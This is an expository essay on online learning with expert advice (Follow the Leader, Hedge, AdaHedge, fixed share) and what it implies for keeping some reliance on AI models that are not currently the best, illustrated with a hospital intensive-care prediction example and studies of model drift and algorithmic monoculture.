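# Should societies keep relying partly on AI models that are not currently the best?

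## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

Suppose a health service has five AI models that estimate which hospital patients will need intensive care within a day, and it has to decide how much to rely on each. Every Monday it chooses which model's estimates the wards will use, and every Sunday it scores all five against what happened to the patients. One model scores best in the first month and still scores best in most weeks four years later. By then the obvious policy is to use that model for every patient and stop paying for the other four.

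That policy is right if next year resembles the last four. It may be wrong if conditions change, or if the Sunday score was never a good measure of what the service cares about. The dispute is over whether the service, or a whole society facing the same kind of choice, should keep relying to a small extent on models that are not currently the best, even while every new week of results counts against them. Online learning theory, which studies repeated decisions made without knowing the future, has exact results for a simplified form of this choice.

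### Rounds, losses and regret

The simplified form is called prediction with expert advice. The "experts" can be anything that gives advice, and here they are AI models. In each round, a learner gives every model a weight, which is its share of the learner's reliance, and the weights add up to one. Each model then receives a loss, a number usually between 0 (no error) and 1 (as bad as possible). The learner's own loss is the weighted average of the models' losses. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) note in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that this average is also the expected loss from picking one model at random, with the weights as the probabilities. A weight of 10 per cent can therefore mean using a model for one patient in ten, or for one week in ten chosen at random.

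Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of some comparison, most often the single model that turned out best. Over $T$ rounds, with $w_{t,k}$ for the weight of model $k$ in round $t$ and $\ell_{t,k}$ for its loss,

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k} w_{t,k}\,\ell_{t,k} \;-\; \min_k \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,k}.$$

According to the historical notes in Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the word "regret" seems to come from a 1951 paper by Milnor, and Savage, whose idea it names, thought it too emotionally charged. The book's theorems assume very little about where the losses come from. The bounds on regret hold even if an adversary chooses the losses to make the learner fail, which is why the theory suits concerns about changes that nobody can forecast. But regret only compares the learner with the best of the available models, so if all five are bad, a learner can have low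 regret and still harm a great many patients. Low regret therefore doesn't assure good results under misspecification, which means that no available model is right or that the loss measures something other than what people care about.

Forecasters use these methods in practice. *From Many Models, One* (2025) weights competing macroeconomic models by two of the standard rules, Follow the Leader and Hedge. Follow the Leader puts all weight on the leader, which is the model with the best record so far. Hedge shrinks a model's weight as its losses grow.

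A made-up example with two models over six weeks illustrates the quantities involved. The service keeps 90 per cent of its weight on Model A throughout, even though something changes between week 4 and week 5. Model B is the minority model, meaning one that is not the leader and holds a small weight.

| Loss in week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
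| Model B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Service (90% A, 10% B) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.97 |

Model B has the lowest total loss, so the service's regret is 0.27. It would have been 0.30 with everything on Model A. The minority share added 0.08 to the service's loss in the first four weeks and removed 0.11 in the last two, a net reduction of only 0.03. A share that stays small therefore protects almost nobody. Changing the shares helps more. If the service swaps the two weights after seeing week 5, its loss in week 6 is 0.26 instead of 0.74. The case for a minority share therefore has to be mainly that it makes a later, larger move possible, or at least quicker.

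Model B is also an odd benchmark, since it did badly for four of the six weeks. With hindsight, the service would have used Model A for four weeks and then Model B, for a total loss of 0.9. Measured against that sequence, its regret is 1.07. Theorists call this tracking regret, meaning regret against the best sequence of models with a limited number of changes. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) justifies this measure by noting that regret against one fixed model is meaningful only where a single model does well throughout. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) divide the rounds into sections and compare the learner with a different model in each. Adaptive regret, a closely related measure, compares the learner with the best model on a given stretch of rounds. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012)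 treat both measures as special cases of one quantity in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*. The standard algorithm for keeping tracking regret low is fixed share, introduced by Herbster and Warmuth (1998) in *Tracking the Best Expert*, which redistributes a fixed fraction of the total weight among the models after every round.

### Shift, monoculture and polyculture

A distribution shift happened between week 4 and week 5. This is a change in the cases a model receives, or in the right answers to them, after the period its record covers. The Covid-19 pandemic caused both kinds. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports a change in inputs, in which new diagnosis codes came into use and models built on the older codes did worse from 2020 onwards. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*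 describes a change in the right answer. A model that learned to predict death from Covid-19 before vaccination would badly overestimate the risk afterwards, for a patient whose scan might look much the same. The review *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that hospitals also had to switch off a widely used sepsis alarm during the pandemic because it could not handle the change in patients.

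Slower shifts are harder to see. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, although nobody changed the models, the definitions of their inputs or their decision thresholds. One predicted deterioration on the ward, much like the models in the opening example. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, was 0.82 in validation and 0.78 from the seventh month of use. The AUROC of a system that used radiology images fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The ward model's probabilities became less reliable before its ranking did. Within six months its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close to the average, fell from 1.01 to 0.88, while its AUROC fell by only 0.01. The decline was much more closely associated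 with missing and late data than with changes in the patient population.

The study is good evidence that a trusted model can decay without anyone changing it, although it covered only four systems in one organisation. Because the comparison included no rival models, it does not show that another model would have overtaken the trusted one. A rival that depended on the same late laboratory results might have decayed as well.

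In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) define monoculture as the use of the same algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. In a polyculture, different algorithms make different decisions of that type. The terms come from farming, where one disease can destroy an entire single-species crop. Hedden and Raghavan do not think the analogy settles much, and after reviewing the usual objections to monoculture, they conclude that it is less harmful than its critics suppose.

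For questions about shift, the definition of monoculture needs to be somewhat looser, because five hospitals with five products built on near-copies of one model are in most respects a monoculture too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that there is no neutral way to decide how similar the models must be. The answer depends on how much agreement is expected from independent models, and on which models and test items are counted. Two good models will agree on easy cases simply because both are right. Monoculture is then a matter of degree, and anyone who claims to have found one needs to state the level of agreement they expected.

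An ensemble is a single system that combines the outputs of several models. If every firm uses the same ensemble, Hedden and Raghavan count that as a monoculture, although the ensemble may contain more variety than a market in which firms use different but similar models.

### What "weight" can mean for a society

In the mathematics, a model's weight determines both how much of that model's loss the learner incurs now and how ready the learner is to turn to that model later. Outside the mathematics, one can change without the other.

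Taken most literally, relying partly on a model that is not currently the best means using it for a share of real work. For example, one hospital in ten might use such a model. Its patients would bear the consequences of the model's errors, and its staff would stay practised in using it.

The service runs a tested standby on the same patients as the leader but doesn't use it for live decisions. The service records the standby's estimates, scores them on Sunday with the rest, and occasionally rehearses the changeover. This takes computing and staff time, but no patient gets a worse estimate because of it. This arrangement also fits one assumption of the expert-advice setting rather well, that the learner sees every model's loss in every round, however the models are weighted.

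The cheapest option is a stored copy, which is a file with the model's parameters and perhaps the software to run it. It prevents the permanent loss of the model but protects against little else, because nobody knows how well the model would do on this month's patients and nobody has practised using it.

A theorem about a 10 per cent weight applies directly only if "relying partly" on a model means giving it a share of use. People can easily confuse this reading with others, for instance by defending live use of a worse model by arguing that old models are cheap to store.

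### The argument in six premises

The case for a permanent minority share needs the following.

1. The leader may stop being the best model, and nobody can say when.
2. Reliance on a model, once lost, is slow to rebuild.
3. People will notice when the leader fails.
4. Some minority model will then do better.
5. Markets alone keep too little variety.
6. Keeping the minority share costs less than it can be expected to save.

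If all six premises hold, a society should deliberately keep some reliance on models other than the leader. Each premise is necessary. If a service could restore a discarded model within a day, it should discard the model and restore it only when needed. A standby is useless if nobody finds out that the leader has failed, or if both fail on the same patients. And if firms already keep enough variety for their own reasons, no policy is needed.

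The theory most directly supports the claim that lost reliance is slow to rebuild. Hedge multiplies weights, and *The Blessing and the Curse of the Multiplicative Updates* describes how this makes good models gain weight exponentially fast but wipes out the alternatives too quickly. Suppose the leader's loss is 0.2 lower than a rival's each week for 200 weeks, which leaves the rival 40 behind in total. If a shift then makes the rival better by 0.5 a week, it needs 80 weeks to draw level, and a rule that goes by total loss will favour the old leader for about a year and a half after the rival became better. But a hospital board doesn't have to follow such a rule and can switch after two bad months. For a society, the claim needs other support, such as the time it takes to train staff, renew contracts and get neglected software working, which will differ a lot between fields.

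Noticing a decline also takes time. In Kopanitsa's study, the outcomes that would reveal an error arrived after one to three days for the ward system, but after two to eight weeks for a system that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics. Missing inputs gave earlier warning because they were visible at once. A service that monitors such signs can probably catch a decline some weeks before the outcomes confirm it, though the signs don't show which other model would do better.

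There is already reason for doubt on that point. Hedden and Raghavan expect different algorithms to make correlated errors, because their training data overlap and they draw on similar information about each case. The premises are also not independent. A shift large enough for everyone to notice, such as a pandemic, may well damage every model at once. And a spare model is cheap to keep if it closely resembles the leader, but that resemblance also makes it unlikely to help.

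Markets may not preserve a variety of models on their own. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two firms that each hire one candidate, using either a private ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under fairly mild conditions on the rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to adopt the shared algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two would make better hires on average if both used their own rankings. This harm can occur without any shift in conditions. Hedden and Raghavan reply that competition can also encourage variety, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Still, the hiring model shows that individually sensible choices can remove variety that everyone would be better off keeping. Evidence is needed to establish how often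 this happens and how much harm it does.

The last premise compares a definite expense with an uncertain saving, so whether it holds depends on how likely a shift is and which kind of weight the society keeps.

### From one learner to a society

Theorems about regret concern one learner with one set of weights. The health service comes close to this because it has a weekly score and the authority to decide which patients get which model. A society has no such authority. Hedden and Raghavan point out about their own models that no social planner can simply choose the right algorithm. Hospitals, firms and ministries choose for themselves, and a society's "weights" are the shares that result. Applying the theorems to those shares is an interpretation whose fit has to be checked case by case.

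The mathematics fits best where one body controls how much reliance each model gets and can add up the losses on a common scale. It fits less well where the losses fall on different people, because the learner's loss is an average, and a patient in the unlucky tenth does not benefit from better results for the other nine tenths. Also, in the mathematics, a model's weight does not affect its quality, whereas a real model with few users may lose its income and engineers and get worse as a result. That would make lost reliance even harder to rebuild, but for a reason the theorems do not cover.

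Choices can also interact. Two firms cannot hire the same person, so even firms that share one ranking must work down it, and Hedden and Raghavan find that this forces some exploration. They leave medicine to later work because its structure is different. One hospital's use of a model does not stop another from using it, so competition of this kind would not keep a second model in use.

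## Following the best model so far, or spreading reliance

The health service's plan to use the top-scoring model for every patient is a version of Follow the Leader. This rule gives all the weight to the model with the lowest total loss so far, or splits it equally if several models tie for lowest. The size of the lead makes no difference, so a model ahead by 0.01 gets the same weight as one ahead by 40.

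### When the leader stays ahead

Follow the Leader's regret rises only in weeks when the leader changes, however bad the other weeks are. Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu (2024) show in *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning* that if Model A led before this week and Model B leads after it, the regret to date rises by exactly the margin by which A now trails B. If each week's losses lie between 0 and 1, a change of leader adds at most 1, so the total regret can't exceed the number of changes, as de Rooij and colleagues also prove.

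If each round's losses are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the best model's average loss is lower than every other's by at least $\Delta$, the lead changes only a finite number of times. Luck may put a worse model ahead at first, but after $t$ rounds the best model's expected lead is at least $\Delta t$, while chance fluctuations grow only like $\sqrt{t}$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a particular worse model is still ahead to $e^{-t\Delta^2/2}$. For $\Delta = 0.1$, this limit is 61 per cent after 100 rounds, 8 per cent after 500 and under 1 per cent after 1,000. These limits have a finite sum over infinitely many rounds, so the best model eventually keeps the lead and regret stops growing.

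By the same reasoning, the regret is of order $(\ln N)/\Delta$, because it takes roughly $(\ln N)/\Delta^2$ rounds to distinguish the best of $N$ models from the rest, and relying on a slightly worse one adds about $\Delta$ per round. No method improves on that order. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) proves that for any method there is some unchanging distribution on which its regret reaches $(\ln N)/(256\Delta)$, given at least four models, a gap below a quarter and enough rounds. *On Minimaxity of Follow the Leader Strategy in the Stochastic Setting* (Kotłowski) gives a sharper result for losses that are always 0 or 1. In that case Follow the Leader is the minimax strategy, meaning that no other strategy has a better worst case over unchanging distributions.

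A thousand weekly rounds would take 19 years, but the inequality allows for the noisiest possible losses. A weekly score averaged over hundreds of patients fluctuates much less than a single patient's outcome, so the service could probably identify its best model within months.

### A sequence that defeats the rule

If the distribution can change, Follow the Leader can do about as badly as any rule could. In the standard example, two models take turns failing after a first round that leaves their totals slightly unequal.

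| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Model A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Loss of Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Leader before the round | tie | B | A | B | A | B | |
| Loss of Follow the Leader | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.25 |

From round 2 onwards, the leader is always the model about to fail. After 1,000 rounds, Follow the Leader has lost 999.25, while the two models have lost 499.5 and 500. Its regret is therefore close to 500, and a permanent even split between the models would have avoided nearly all of it.

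A small change at the start of the sequence reverses the result. De Rooij and colleagues also tried a sequence in which Model A loses 1 and Model B loses 0 in each of the first two rounds, before the alternation begins. Because Model B then leads by 1 or 2 after every round, Follow the Leader finishes the thousand rounds with a regret of 0.5, even though the models are just as erratic as before.

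Two diagnostic models are unlikely to alternate like this by accident, but an opponent could arrange something close to it. A spammer, for instance, could test each message against whichever filter is in use. An opponent can exploit any predictable rule that puts all its weight on one of two models, including Follow the Leader. Suppose that in every round the chosen model has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After $T$ rounds the rule has lost $T$. The two models' losses also add up to $T$, so the better one has lost at most $T/2$, and the regret is at least $T/2$.

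An opponent can exploit a learner that always follows the best model so far, because its choice is predictable. Spreading reliance across models removes this weakness, and so does choosing at random. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* describes a random method, which adds a random amount to each model's total error before picking the model with the lowest result. When two models have nearly equal totals, an opponent can't tell which one the learner will use.

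### Hedge and its bound

Hedge spreads the weight by formula. All $N$ models start with equal weights. After each round Hedge multiplies every weight by a factor that shrinks as the model's loss grows, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one:

$$w_{t+1,k} = \frac{w_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{t,k}}}{\sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{t,j}}}.$$

The positive number η is the learning rate. If η is 1 and two equally weighted models have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, their weights become 60 and 40 per cent. After another week with the same losses, the weights are 69 and 31 per cent. A very high learning rate turns Hedge into Follow the Leader, and a rate near zero keeps the weights almost equal.

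De Rooij and colleagues give a short derivation of the standard guarantee. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the price of starting with no idea which model is best, and faster learning reduces it. The second is the price of overreacting to single rounds, and faster learning raises it. The two are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives

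$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

For the thousand-round sequence above, this bound limits Hedge's regret to 18.6, while Follow the Leader's is about 500. For the health service's five models over four years of weekly rounds, the limit is 12.9, or about 0.06 a week. With fifty models it would be only 20.2, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Some textbooks give a bound twice as large. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), for example, derives $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ by a simpler argument, for the same algorithm with half the learning rate.

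Hedge's guarantee can't be improved much. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, show that $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ is the best possible leading term when there are many models and the losses are the worst possible. For five models, their formulas give a long-run optimum of about $0.69\sqrt{T}$, 23 per cent below Hedge's bound.

Calder and Drenska also analyse a version of the game that ends at a random time. When one model is far ahead, the optimal player's weight on each trailing model falls exponentially as the leader's advantage grows. So if success means low regret against one fixed model, even the best possible defence against a hostile sequence reduces the weight on trailing models to almost nothing. An argument for a permanent minimum share has to use another measure of success, such as tracking regret.

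Suppose Model A loses 0 in each of the first 500 rounds and 1 in each of the next 500, and Model B does the reverse. Both end with a total loss of 500. Hedge, with the learning rate above, loses about 10 in the first half and 491 in the second. Its regret against one fixed model is 0.5, although it relied on the wrong model for nearly all of the second half. Its tracking regret is 500.5, because a learner that switched from A to B after round 500 would have lost nothing. Hedge's bound applies only to regret against a fixed model, so it doesn't limit tracking regret when the best model changes. The sharing step in fixed share is meant to shorten the delay in moving to the new best model.

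One can also compare the learner with a fixed mixture of models. In the alternating part of the bad sequence, Hedge does slightly worse than a permanent even split, because after every round it leans towards the model that has just done well and is about to fail. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues prove in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* that any method that keeps its regret against the best model to order $\sqrt{T}$ must, on some sequences, also fall behind the plain average by order $\sqrt{T}$. Their own algorithm, Phased Aggression, starts close to a fixed split chosen in advance and moves away from it only as the best model pulls ahead. It never falls more than a constant amount behind that split, but its guarantee against the best model is worse by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $T$. This may suit an organisation that mainly wants to limit how badly it can do.

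### Is hedging always expensive?

De Rooij and colleagues wrote in 2014 that Hedge-type algorithms typically keep accumulating regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ even on easy data, where Follow the Leader's regret stays bounded. If so, a service that hedges across models would keep adding to its losses relative to the best single model, however long the data stayed easy.

Mourtada and Gaïffas show that this depends on how one sets the learning rate. They take the easiest case imaginable, in which one model always loses 0 and the others always lose 1. Hedge with a fixed rate tuned to $T$ rounds still has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, because a rate low enough for a long hostile sequence is far too cautious here. With two models and a thousand rounds, the regret comes to about 10, against 0.5 for Follow the Leader. But if the rate starts high and falls as $2\sqrt{(\ln N)/t}$, and the losses come from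 an unchanging distribution with gap Δ, then with three or more models the expected shortfall against the best model never exceeds

$$\frac{4\ln N + 25}{\Delta},$$

however long the process runs. The worst-case guarantee rises only to $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, about 1.4 times the fixed-rate bound.

The constants in this result are large. With five models and a gap of 0.1, the limit is 314, which is lower than the worst-case guarantee only after about 61,000 rounds. The paper's simulations are more informative about ordinary use. In one, ten models had average losses between 0.3 and 0.5, and Hedge with a falling rate did nearly as well as Follow the Leader.

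Hedge loses little in settled conditions because it gradually shifts its weight away from worse models. A rule that kept 10 per cent of its weight on a model worse by 0.1 would lose an extra 0.01 per round indefinitely, whereas Hedge's weight on that model shrinks so fast that its total future extra loss is finite. Hedge's small loss is therefore poor evidence that keeping a permanent share on a worse model would also lose little.

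A falling rate also has a weakness when the near-best models make almost the same errors as the best one, which matters for AI models built from similar materials. Mourtada and Gaïffas construct such cases, in which Hedge with a falling rate can still have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, while some methods that adapt to the data have regret of order $\ln N$.

AdaHedge, which de Rooij and colleagues developed, is an adaptive method. It sets its learning rate by what disagreement among the models has cost so far. The measure of that cost in one round is the mixability gap,

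$$\delta_t = \sum_k w_{t,k}\,\ell_{t,k} + \frac{1}{\eta_t}\ln \sum_k w_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta_t \ell_{t,k}}.$$

The mixability gap is zero if all the models have the same loss, close to zero if one model holds nearly all the weight, and large when the weight is spread over models whose losses differ. AdaHedge sets its learning rate to $\ln N$ divided by the sum of all past mixability gaps. It therefore begins as Follow the Leader and becomes more cautious only after disagreements between the models have added to that sum. For losses between 0 and 1, its regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln N} + \tfrac{4}{3}\ln N + 2$. Rounds in which every model has the same loss do not change its weights, which is useful if the models agree on most cases.

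However, AdaHedge's caution can reinforce itself. A few difficult early rounds lower the learning rate, which makes the weights more equal, so later disagreements between the models cause more loss and lower the rate again. In a simulation where the two models' total losses were 508 and 492 after a thousand rounds, AdaHedge's regret kept growing, while Follow the Leader had hardly any. In another, with totals of 532 and 468, AdaHedge's weight settled on the better model quickly enough for its regret to level off.

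FlipFlop, from the same paper, alternates between Follow the Leader and AdaHedge. It keeps a separate running total of mixability gaps for the rounds spent on each. It begins with Follow the Leader, switches to AdaHedge once the Follow the Leader total exceeds 1.91 times the AdaHedge total, and switches back once the AdaHedge total exceeds 1.24 times the Follow the Leader total. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of Follow the Leader, plus 3.73, and is also within a constant factor of AdaHedge's worst-case guarantee, apart from lower-order terms. Running Hedge with the two rules as experts, which is the more obvious way to combine them, would lose the benefit of Follow the Leader on easy data because it adds regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

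For five models, the lower-order terms come to about 71, a third of the most that anyone could lose in 208 weekly rounds, so the worst-case half of FlipFlop's guarantee is weak over four years. Lower-order terms can also matter over long periods. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) studies losses that are usually moderate and occasionally enormous. With such losses, the supposedly minor term in earlier adaptive guarantees, often the largest single loss, can outgrow everything else in the bound. The paper gives algorithms that avoid this problem.

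Banerjee and colleagues found a simpler way to combine the two guarantees, which they call SMART. The learner uses Follow the Leader and tracks its regret, which it can compute after every round from the changes of leader. If that regret exceeds the worst-case guarantee of a safer method, the learner switches once to that method and starts a new record. A skier follows the same rule by renting skis until the total rent equals the price of a pair, then buying. Regret is at most twice the smaller of Follow the Leader's regret and the safer method's guarantee, plus 1. Choosing the threshold at random reduces the factor from 2 to 1.58, and no method can reduce it below 1.43.

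The health service would use the leading model for every patient until the extra loss from changes of leader reached the threshold of 12.9 calculated above, then spread its reliance with Hedge. If the lead seldom changed, the service would never hedge. So hedging does not always add much to prediction losses, because a learner can have a worst-case guarantee while keeping its extra loss within a small multiple of that from following the leader. None of these bounds include the expense of running five models.

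### When full concentration is safe

Relying only on the best model so far is safe if conditions do not change, one model is clearly better than the rest, and the service observes every model's losses.

"No shift" means that the same model stays best. Its losses may still fluctuate, and they needn't be independent from week to week. Mourtada and Gaïffas get nearly the same guarantee for Hedge if, after some round, the best model's lead in total loss always stays above $\Delta t$. But conditions can change even while the same model keeps the lead. In the example of two models that each do well for 500 rounds, Model A stays ahead on total loss until the final round. Follow the Leader loses 1 in every round of the second half and still ends with a regret of only 0.5, so a service that monitored only its regret would miss the change.

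A longer record can reveal smaller gaps between models. With the noisiest losses, t = 208 rounds can separate N = 5 models only if the gap is well above $\sqrt{(\ln N)/t}$, which is about 0.09. If the gap is smaller, a worse model may lead, but under unchanging conditions this does little harm. Relying for four years on a model that is worse by 0.001 per round adds about 0.2 to the total loss. Near-ties are dangerous mainly when an opponent, or a regular pattern in the cases, can make each new leader do badly once it is chosen.

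Hedge can tolerate some errors in the record of losses. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting where the true losses come from an unchanging distribution, but an adversary may alter what the learner sees. If the largest alteration in each round, summed over all rounds, is $C$, Hedge with a falling learning rate has regret of order $(\ln N)/\Delta + C$, and it doesn't need to know $C$. A coding fault that distorts scores by 0.5 for ten weeks gives a $C$ of 5 and does limited harm. An error that recurs every week makes $C$ grow for as long as the process runs. If the Sunday score overstates the leader's performance by 0.05 and a rival is actually better by 0.03, the wrong model can stay in the lead permanently.

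Follow the Leader also needs the losses of models that have no weight. Once the service stops running the other four models, it sees only the leader's results, so the leader stays in first place however bad those results become. Using one model for every patient therefore meets these conditions if the others keep running as tested standbys, but not if the service stops paying for them as planned.

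## Fixed share: a minimum weight for every model

Because Hedge multiplies weights, it is slow to return to a model that has done badly for a long time. *The Blessing and the Curse of the Multiplicative Updates*, a lecture that Manfred Warmuth gave in 2010, compares this process to selection among RNA strands in a test tube, where a litre of solution holds about $10^{20}$ strands. Suppose one of two models loses 0.2 a week, the other loses 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.5. After 200 weeks, Hedge's weight on the worse model is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. A strand that rare would still have about 400 copies in a litre of solution, and these could multiply again if conditions came to favour them, but a health service with a million patients would have none left on the model.

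Hedge's formula works with fractions of any size, so it assumes that every model keeps some share, however small. Even then, if the two models swap places after week 200, the newly better model's share takes about another 200 weeks to recover.

### The sharing step

The fixed-share algorithm of Herbster and Warmuth adds one step to Hedge. After seeing the week's losses, the learner first carries out Hedge's update, which gives model $k$ an intermediate weight $v_{t,k}$. It then takes a fraction α of every model's weight and divides the proceeds equally among all $N$ models:

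$$w_{t+1,k} = \frac{\alpha}{N} + (1-\alpha)\,v_{t,k}.$$

The fraction α is the sharing rate. With five models and α = 0.01, a leader with 96 per cent of the weight after Hedge's update loses 0.96 percentage points, gets 0.2 back and ends the week at 95.24 per cent. A model that had almost no weight ends it at 0.2 per cent, which is α/N, the minimum for any model. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes that a rate of 0 gives an ordinary Hedge-type mixture and a rate of 1 gives a permanent fixed split.

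In Herbster and Warmuth's version, a model gets none of its contribution back, so their rate is $(N-1)/N$ times the α used here. This difference matters only when comparing numbers from different papers.

A learner can also impose the minimum directly, by running Hedge and adjusting the weights whenever one falls too low. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for the two methods. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* sets the minimum at the number of segments divided by $TN$, where a segment is a stretch of weeks in which the same model stays best. For ten models over 520 weeks with four changes of best model, this is 5/5,200, or about 0.1 per cent per model. The nine minority models would be guaranteed only 0.9 per cent in total, far less than the 10 per cent that the health service gave Model B in the first example.

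### What the minimum costs and saves in an example

Suppose the two models swap performance after week 200, so that the one that lost 0.6 a week now loses 0.2, and the one that lost 0.2 now loses 0.6. The table compares Hedge with fixed share at three sharing rates, all with a learning rate of 0.5 and equal starting weights.

| Sharing rate α | Minority weight after 200 weeks | Weeks until it overtakes | Loss, weeks 1–200 | Loss, weeks 201–400 | Total loss |
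|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Hedge) | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | 200 | 41.5 | 118.7 | 160.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.28% | 27 | 41.7 | 51.0 | 92.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 16 | 43.5 | 48.3 | 91.8 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 6 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 116.5 |

Follow the Leader does no better than Hedge. It loses 40.2 in the first half and 120 in the second, when it keeps following the old leader because that model's total loss stays lower until week 400. A learner who knew the date of the swap would lose 80 in all.

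At α = 0.01 the guaranteed minimum is 0.5 per cent, but the minority model's weight settles at 2.7 per cent. At that level, the model loses about 19 per cent of its weight each week, or half a percentage point, and sharing gives the same amount back. After the swap, the ratio of its weight to the other model's grows by 22 per cent a week. The ratio has to grow 36-fold for the two weights to be equal, which would take 18 weeks at that rate, but continued sharing shortens this to 16.

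Recovery time depends on the logarithm of the starting weight, so even a small share shortens it greatly. Cutting α from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the minority weight to a tenth of its previous size but delays the changeover by only 11 weeks. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 brings the changeover forward by 10 weeks but adds about 14 units of loss in the first half. It also adds about 10 units in the second half, because the rule then keeps 21 per cent of the weight on what is now the worse model.

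Fixed share at α = 0.01 loses about 2.0 units more than Hedge in the first 200 weeks and about 70 units less in the next 200. Dividing 2.0 by 70 gives a break-even probability of about 3 per cent. If the chance of such a swap is higher than that, keeping the minority model reduces expected loss. For α = 0.001, the extra loss is 0.2 units, the later reduction is 68 and the break-even probability is 0.3 per cent.

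These figures favour fixed share in several ways. They include the premium only up to week 200, but a service that sees no shift will keep incurring it, and including the next 200 calm weeks raises the 3 per cent to about 6. They also assume that the new conditions last. If the models swapped back after 20 weeks, fixed share would have saved only 2.3 units by then, and the swap would have to be about 90 per cent likely to justify the premium. Finally, the figures assume that the minority model is certain to be the right one after the shift, and they include only its prediction losses, not the cost of keeping it running.

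So the 3 per cent figure comes from one favourable case. Even so, keeping a small minimum weight loses far less than being stuck for 200 weeks.

### Where the guarantee comes from

The proof of the tracking guarantee treats each whole sequence of models as if it were a single expert. Over $T$ weeks there are $N^T$ possible sequences, such as "A for 200 weeks, then B for 200". *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) presents the argument this way for a family of algorithms that includes fixed share.

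First, each sequence of models gets a starting weight equal to its probability under a random process. The process picks the first model at random, each with probability $1/N$. Each week after that, it keeps the current model with probability $1-\alpha$, and with probability $\alpha$ it draws a model at random from all $N$, possibly the same one again. Sequences with few changes therefore start with much more weight than sequences with many.

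The learner then runs Hedge on the sequences. Tracking each sequence separately would take far too much computation, but the learner needs only one number per model, because the weights of all sequences that use model $k$ in a given week add up to exactly the fixed-share weight of model $k$.

Finally, use Hedge's guarantee. When the starting weights are unequal, Hedge's regret against an expert that began with weight $p$ is at most $\ln(1/p)/\eta + \eta T/8$. A sequence with $S$ changes has a starting weight of at least $\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\alpha}{N}\right)^S (1-\alpha)^{T-1-S}$. Substituting that for $p$ gives the bound that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove directly:

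$$\text{tracking regret} \le \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln N + S\ln\frac{N}{\alpha} + (T-1-S)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right] + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The term $\ln N$ accounts for finding the first good model, as in Hedge. Each change of best model adds $\ln(N/\alpha)$, because the new best model may have to rise from the minimum weight of $\alpha/N$. Each week without a change adds $\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$, which is close to $\alpha$ and results from keeping the minimum. The last term, also in Hedge, accounts for overreacting to single weeks.

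For the two-model example with α = 0.01, the four parts of the bound are 1.4, 10.6, 8.0 and 25, which add up to 45. The actual tracking regret was 11.8. More than half of the bound is the allowance for overreaction, which has to cover losses that vary as wildly as possible, but the losses in the example were perfectly steady.

### How loose the guarantee is

The gap is wider for longer and more complicated cases. With ten models, 520 weeks, four changes, and the best values of α and η, the bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues is about 102 units of loss. Hedge's bound for the same number of models and weeks is 24.5, but it compares Hedge with one fixed model, which is a much easier standard to meet.

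A bound of 102 allows nearly 0.2 of extra loss every week for ten years. In the two-model example, a permanent even split does about that badly, losing 0.4 a week when the better model loses 0.2. So when good and bad models differ by 0.4, the general guarantee is very weak, and organisations should not use it to estimate how much extra loss fixed share will cause.

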